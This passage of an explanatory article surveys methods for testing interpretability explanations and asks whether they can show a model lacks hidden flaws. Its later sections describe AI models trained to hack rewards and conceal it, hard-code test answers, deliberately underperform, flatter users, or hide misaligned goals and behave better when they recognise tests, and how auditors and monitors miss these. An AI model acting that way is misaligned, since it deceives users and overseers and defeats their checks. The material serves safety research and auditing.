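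2. For A, pick a random input whose first number is above 3, for example one that starts with 4. The other two numbers shouldn't affect A, so take them from an unrelated input. A now runs on (4, 9, 3).
3. For B, pick a random input whose second number is 3 or less, and take the other numbers from an unrelated input. B now runs on (6, 2, 0).
4. Run C on any random input, such as (1, 8, 5).
5. Pass the results of A, B and C to D, and compare the model's answer with "yes".

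If the explanation is right, the model still answers "yes", even though none of the original numbers remain. But suppose A really checks whether the first and third numbers add up to more than 9. They add up to 12 in the original input but 7 in (4, 9, 3), so A gives "no" and the model answers wrongly.

The auditor repeats this for many inputs and computes the share of performance that survives:

score = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after swaps) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss)

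Redwood Research tested an explanation of how a small transformer checks whether parentheses balance. Two less detailed versions of the explanation scored 88 and 84 percent. The full version, which required combining values from as many as 51 inputs in one run, scored 72 percent. The researchers also tested an explanation of induction, the continuation of a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, in a two-layer model. A simple version scored 35 percent, and adding pathways raised the score to 86 percent.

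Causal scrubbing can be slow because it may recompute a part once for every path from that part to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the diagram. It also needs other inputs with exactly the right properties, which a dataset may not contain. For a continuous quantity, it can't swap values that are close but not equal.

### Whether causal scrubbing is too strict

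Making every swap at once lets small inaccuracies accumulate. If ten swaps each remove 3 percent of the remaining performance, about 74 percent is left, even though each part of the explanation is nearly right. Gao and colleagues found that one of the method's two conditions alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. One commenter on the original post was enthusiastic about the method but worried that it was too strict for real circuits.

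One of the method's authors later argued that the method makes explanations look bad because most of them are unimpressive. Good explanations of small networks can apparently pass. Another commenter, who had written a separate implementation, reported that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well.

How strict the test should be depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. A claim that nothing else in the model affects a behavior requires a test that scrambles everything else. For a more modest claim, the auditor can test a less detailed diagram, which permits fewer swaps. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to interpret a middling score. One of the researchers said it was a substantial mistake to think they knew what such scores meant. There is therefore no established pass mark, though scores can help auditors compare two explanations of the same behavior.

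The test is too lenient in other respects. It can't distinguish a detector of one feature from a detector of another if the two features always occur together in the data. An explanation can also score too high if it omits a part of the model that normally works against the right answer, because scrambling that part helps the model and offsets damage elsewhere. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add the omitted detail that changes the score most.

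### Random and adversarial ablation

The usual sufficiency test has a similar weakness. It ablates everything outside a circuit at once, so two units that push the answer in opposite directions can cancel out and both seem unimportant.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use random partial ablations instead. Their method splits a model's weights into many simple pieces and estimates each piece's importance g for a given input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). It then multiplies the piece by

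m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. Essential pieces stay intact and removable ones shrink by random amounts. If the importance estimates are right, the output should hardly change.

Suppose the right answer leads by 2, and this lead includes contributions of 5 and −5 from two supposedly removable units. Removing both leaves the lead at 2 because their contributions cancel. But keeping 10 percent of the first and 80 percent of the second makes the lead 2 + 0.5 − 4 = −1.5, so the answer changes. About 18 percent of random pairs of fractions change the answer, so a few dozen random runs would almost certainly include one. Both units would then have to count as important.

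Random settings of r can miss very rare harmful combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added an adversary, an optimizer that adjusts r step by step to change the output as much as possible. The adversary can ablate a piece only as far as that piece's estimated importance allows.

Without further limits, an adversary can break even a faithful explanation. The many small contributions that make proofs about arithmetic networks difficult usually cancel out, but an adversary can reverse the answer by removing the positive ones and keeping the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this problem by making the adversary keep each piece's r the same across a whole batch of texts. The signs of the contributions differ from text to text, so no single setting can exploit all of them.

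The result also depends on how many steps the adversary takes. Bushnaq and colleagues tested a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and measured how far the adversary could move its predictions, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so the decomposition looks fairly robust or not robust at all depending on when the adversary stops. They say complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but there is no agreed stopping point, so an auditor should choose one before the test. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model.

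An auditor can test an ordinary circuit the same way, by ablating random or adversarial subsets of the units outside it. Many of those units stay partly active, which also limits how much LayerNorm can amplify the circuit.

The values that replace the ablated activations matter too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* tested whether circuits in image models still worked across a continuous range of replacement values. Of the circuits found with mean ablation, only 33 percent passed on one dataset and 56 percent on another. Circuits found by a method that proves that a circuit works across the whole range all passed, and they were about the same size. But finding one took about 90 minutes on average for the first dataset and 12 minutes for the second, compared with a fraction of a second for mean ablation.

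### Counting what the residue carries

To measure how much behavior an explanation leaves out, an auditor can run the model with only the explained parts and record the increase in loss. Loss is hard to interpret by itself, so the auditor then converts it into training compute, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had already reached after 12 percent of its training.

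The auditor should also measure the loss separately for different kinds of input and examine the most affected inputs, because an average can hide them. It also helps to repeat the measurement for circuits of several sizes. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that on the name-finding task, scores for an ordinary model's circuits leveled off after 85 to 90 percent, and closing the remaining gap took a much larger circuit. An auditor can therefore infer little from a small circuit's score of 85 percent about how much they would have to read to account for the rest.

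These measurements take little compute, although comparing them with earlier training requires records that usually only the developer has. They show how much the residue matters on the tested inputs, but not what it does.

### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn measurements like these into a statistical guarantee for new texts from the same source. They replace one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, using only dictionary entries that were active on a separate calibration set. With high probability,

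model's loss ≤ loss with the reconstruction + average change in loss + Δ · (share of new texts that need other entries) + sampling margin

where Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. It is finite because they first mix every prediction equally with uniform guessing.

For layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, the first three terms are 8.73, 3.45 and 0.34 bits, which total about 12.5. The certificate counts as informative if the bound is below 17.0 bits, the figure for guessing uniformly among all tokens, so layer 20 passes. But with the reconstruction in place, the model's top prediction matched the original's only 36 percent of the time. Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 can't pass no matter how many texts the auditor tests, because their first three terms already exceed 17.0 bits.

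The certificate is meant to test whether the reconstruction preserves enough information for prediction. It is a weak way to learn about the model itself, whose loss Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured directly at 5.3 bits, and they say it does not establish what any dictionary entry means or causes. In one control, they assigned the activations to the wrong entries, which made the reconstruction much worse. This shows that the particular entries matter, but they note that a dictionary nobody could interpret might give the same result.

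The separate terms are more useful to an auditor than the pass mark. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, 25 percent of new passages needed an unseen entry when the calibration text was 0.28 million tokens, and 0.3 percent did when it was 2.24 million. An auditor can use that share to estimate how often the model will use entries that nobody has had a chance to examine. All the passages were 32 tokens long and came from English web text, so the estimate may not hold for long conversations or code.

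A stricter pass mark, such as requiring the bound to be within 1 bit of the model's own loss, would make the certificate more meaningful. Layer 30 had the best result of the eight layers tested, but it would have failed that test because its bound was 1.9 bits above the model's loss, even without the sampling margin.

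## From a tested explanation to assurance about the whole model

An auditor whose explanation passes all these tests knows how a model does one thing. Developers and regulators usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model would ever deceive its users. The explanation may be irrelevant to that question, because the model can contain another mechanism that stays inactive on every input the auditor has tried.

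Suppose the invented expense model has a third pathway, which adds 50 to the total if the claim's description contains a certain code and otherwise adds nothing. None of the auditor's 1,000 sample claims contains the code. This time the auditor describes the vendor and amount pathways correctly, and the account predicts every decision on the sample, even after the auditor ablates one of those two pathways. Ablating the third pathway changes nothing on the sample, so a necessity test would mark it as irrelevant. But a $50,000 claim from an unknown vendor that contains the code gets a total of −10 − 1 + 50 = 39, and the model approves it.

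### Three claims of rising difficulty

The easiest claim to support is that a mechanism exists, for instance that the model contains a pathway that checks the vendor. The auditor can support this claim without examining the rest of the model, but needs to show that the interpretation holds on new inputs and at all levels of activation, that control networks without the mechanism score worse, and that changing the pathway has the predicted effect.

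A causal claim links a mechanism to a behavior, for instance that the vendor pathway determines whether the model approves a claim. Supporting a causal claim requires intervening on the full model, measuring how much of the behavior the explanation leaves out, and stating which inputs the causal claim covers. In the example, the causal claim is true for the 1,000 sample claims but not for any claim that contains the code.

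An absence claim, such as that nothing in the model lets fraudulent claims through, covers every pathway and every input. An auditor could support it with a complete account of the model, but nobody has one for a large language model. Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writes that Anthropic, the company he heads, had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may have a billion or more. On those figures, the features found are about 3 percent of the total, so an auditor who finds no deception feature among them has learned little. Theoretical results also limit what anyone can rule out by inspecting a model's weights.

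The alternative is to search for a harmful mechanism and show that the search would probably have found it if it existed. This requires an estimate of how often the search succeeds, which researchers can get by running it on models whose flaws they already know.

### Audits of models with a planted flaw

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the problem, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei reports that some of the successful teams in an exercise of this kind at Anthropic made productive use of interpretability tools. Those teams might have succeeded without the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an exercise in which access to only a model's inputs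 and outputs (black-box access) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to audit. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behavior, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stricter one that also penalized confessions directly.

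The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and it usually had one other tool. It listed ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden behavior. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 percent. It had the model continue many varied openings, supplied by a second language model, as plain text outside the chat format. Two similar black-box tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. The first had the model write the user's messages, and the second began the model's answers for it.

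Five other tools used the model's activations. One listed active sparse autoencoder features, one converted a middle layer's activations into next-token predictions, and one asked a specially trained language model to describe the activations. The other two steered the model, meaning that they added a fixed vector to its activations as it ran. On average, these tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit:

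| Training of the audited models | Average effect of the five internal tools |
|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confessing | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations, weaker training against confessing | Almost none (about 34% with or without them) |
| Documents, stricter training against confessing | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations, stricter training against confessing | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

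An auditor of a real model can't know which row applies, because nobody knows how a hidden flaw in that model would have come about.

### What the readable features contributed

Sparse autoencoders made little difference on any type of model, though they helped with one behavior, skepticism about laws that regulate AI. On one version of the model with this behavior, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the tool that described activations in words, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

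In another case the agents failed even though the autoencoder listed a relevant feature. The model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases, and one active feature concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hard-coded answers. They had good evidence for an existence claim, that the model represented something about programming contests, but never reached a causal claim about what the model did with it.

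The way Sheshadri and colleagues prepared the features may also have hidden some evidence. They collected activations on 50 generic prompts, then had a language model discard every text position where the strongest features didn't share a theme, on the assumption that these were noise. This made the output short enough for an agent to use but favored positions with a clear theme. Generic prompts may also never trigger a narrow behavior. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

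The false leads that Sheshadri and colleagues describe came from other tools. They computed one steering vector from pairs of honest and dishonest responses to make the model more honest. Steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating it. The agents' success rate fell to 22.3 percent, far below their rate with chat alone. As with activation patching, changing the activations produced an output that didn't reflect the model's normal behavior.

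These audits are easier than real ones in some respects. A single, specific flaw trained into a model may leave clearer traces than one that develops by itself. Every audited model also had a planted behavior, and the agent always made ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a harmless model. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

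### How much a failed search proves

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a certain kind of hidden flaw. A search would find the flaw with probability d if it were there, and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is

0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9)

The best tool had a success rate of 58 percent, and with d = 0.58 this probability is 4.5 percent. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent, which gives a probability of 8.0 percent. To lower the probability to 0.1 percent, the auditor would need a search that finds 99.1 percent of such flaws.

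If a tool finds a behavior in half of its runs, five independent runs will all miss it only about 3 percent of the time. But repeating the search doesn't help if the tool can't find the behavior at all. A second tool helps most when it misses different flaws from the first. In *AuditBench*, for example, the agent did slightly worse overall when it read summaries from Petri, an automated tool that holds test conversations with a model. It identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes with a model that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37.

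### Internal evidence in developers' risk reports

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it uses such tests to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk from harmful autonomous actions by Anthropic's models as very low but not fully negligible.

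METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was low. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sorts the public evidence into seven categories, including capability tests, alignment audits, and the observed behavior of deployed models, but interpretability isn't a category of its own. METR's main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations wouldn't make obvious, since the model might be able to hide a bad goal without writing anything about it. Evidence from the model's activations could help here, because a text monitor can read only what the model writes.

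The report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, did use internal evidence. Anthropic wrote that its alignment assessment, which combined interpretability investigations with simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside testing, had found no evidence of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". It also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the assessment found no such evidence, but marks its view on the model's inability to hide its goals as "Uncertain". Both claims are needed to conclude that the model has no such goals, because finding no evidence means little if the model could have hidden it.

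METR's doubts were mostly about behavior. The assessment had missed some minor misaligned actions that turned up elsewhere, so it could have missed others. The model might also recognize artificial scenarios as tests and behave better in them. And Anthropic had not used strong methods, such as further training, to test how well the model could hide its reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Some of the assurance came from this public use, and an auditor doesn't have that evidence before release.

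Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to an absence claim. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic says that each of these makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely". Combining them is reasonable to the extent that they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. If models often recognize tests, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, the assessments of earlier and current models could both be wrong for that reason. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, like the code in the expense example, Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low.

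In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not independently test any finding about the models' internals.

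Internal methods can also make behavioral tests more informative. If researchers can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, they can check whether its good behavior persists. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. But steering can distort the result. The honesty steering in *AuditBench* made models confess to faults they didn't have. Suppressing test awareness could similarly produce bad behavior that the model would never show in use, or suppress bad behavior along with the awareness.

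### Whether interpretability can provide assurance

Amodei is the most prominent defender of interpretability as a source of assurance. He argues that behavior is an unreliable guide to deception, because a deceptive model would behave well while people were watching. He wants a kind of brain scan that is very likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he said Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on reliable diagnosis of even very advanced models within five to ten years. The *AuditBench* results, ten months later, don't suggest that the 2027 goal was close, at least with the tools it tested.

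Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who hold this view judge behavioral tests by a stricter standard than interpretability. Superposition and the errors of current tools prevent very confident conclusions even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. To prove that a model has no mechanism for deception, an auditor would also have to know how much of the model they need to understand, and Nanda asks whether 90 percent would be enough, or 99, or 99.99. He loosely defines high reliability as perhaps a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and concludes that neither interpretability nor behavioral testing is likely to offer it against AI far more capable than people.

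Nanda recommends a portfolio of imperfect methods instead. Two methods that each miss 40 percent of flaws will both miss only 16 percent if their misses are unrelated, but 40 percent if they miss the same flaws. An internal method may therefore be worth having even if it finds fewer flaws than the best behavioral test. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a big convert to probes of a model's activations, but he doesn't expect certainty from them either. When a commenter on his essay mentioned a deception detector with a reported accuracy of 95 to 99 percent, he replied that he would be shocked if probes reached more than 99 percent confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

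The best reply to Nanda came from a commenter on his essay, who pointed out that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same results on every behavioral test, telling them apart requires some evidence from inside the model. The expense model, for example, gives the same results with or without the hidden pathway, as long as no test contains the code. Internal evidence may therefore be necessary for assurance, but this doesn't show that it will be good enough, which is the claim Nanda disputes.

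Another commenter proposed a way to avoid having to prove a negative. An auditor who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only that part, leaving out the rest and anything hidden in it. Others objected that explanations so far cover much less than that, even for the small parts of models they describe. They also doubted that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction counts as understanding, since the exact values of its activations can carry information that nobody has interpreted. A third suggestion was that auditors need only know whether deception in successive models is high and rising or low and falling, which wouldn't require a complete list of mechanisms. It would require a measure that works even when deception is hidden, so researchers would again have to test it on planted flaws.

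Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further than Nanda and recommend spending less on the field. They compare a model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. They doubt that anyone can explain a model's behavior briefly enough for a person to grasp, since its weights can take up terabytes. An explanation that short would have to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

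They also point to the field's record, including the BERT illusion, the difficulties with sparse autoencoders, and work on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

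The argument about rare cases is a serious objection to absence claims, as the hidden pathway in the expense model shows. It has less force against existence and causal claims, because a short explanation of one mechanism can be correct over a stated range of inputs even if no short explanation of the whole model exists. The judgment that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" also looks too harsh in light of later work. Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict a mistake by the full model, and sparse autoencoder features helped an agent uncover a hidden behavior that it usually missed without them.

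Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change traits such as honesty. It is easier to apply to large models because it doesn't require tracing a mechanism. But a pattern found on ordinary inputs can miss rare cases as easily as a circuit can. The honesty steering in *AuditBench*, which used a vector of this general kind, lowered the agent's success rate by 13 percentage points.
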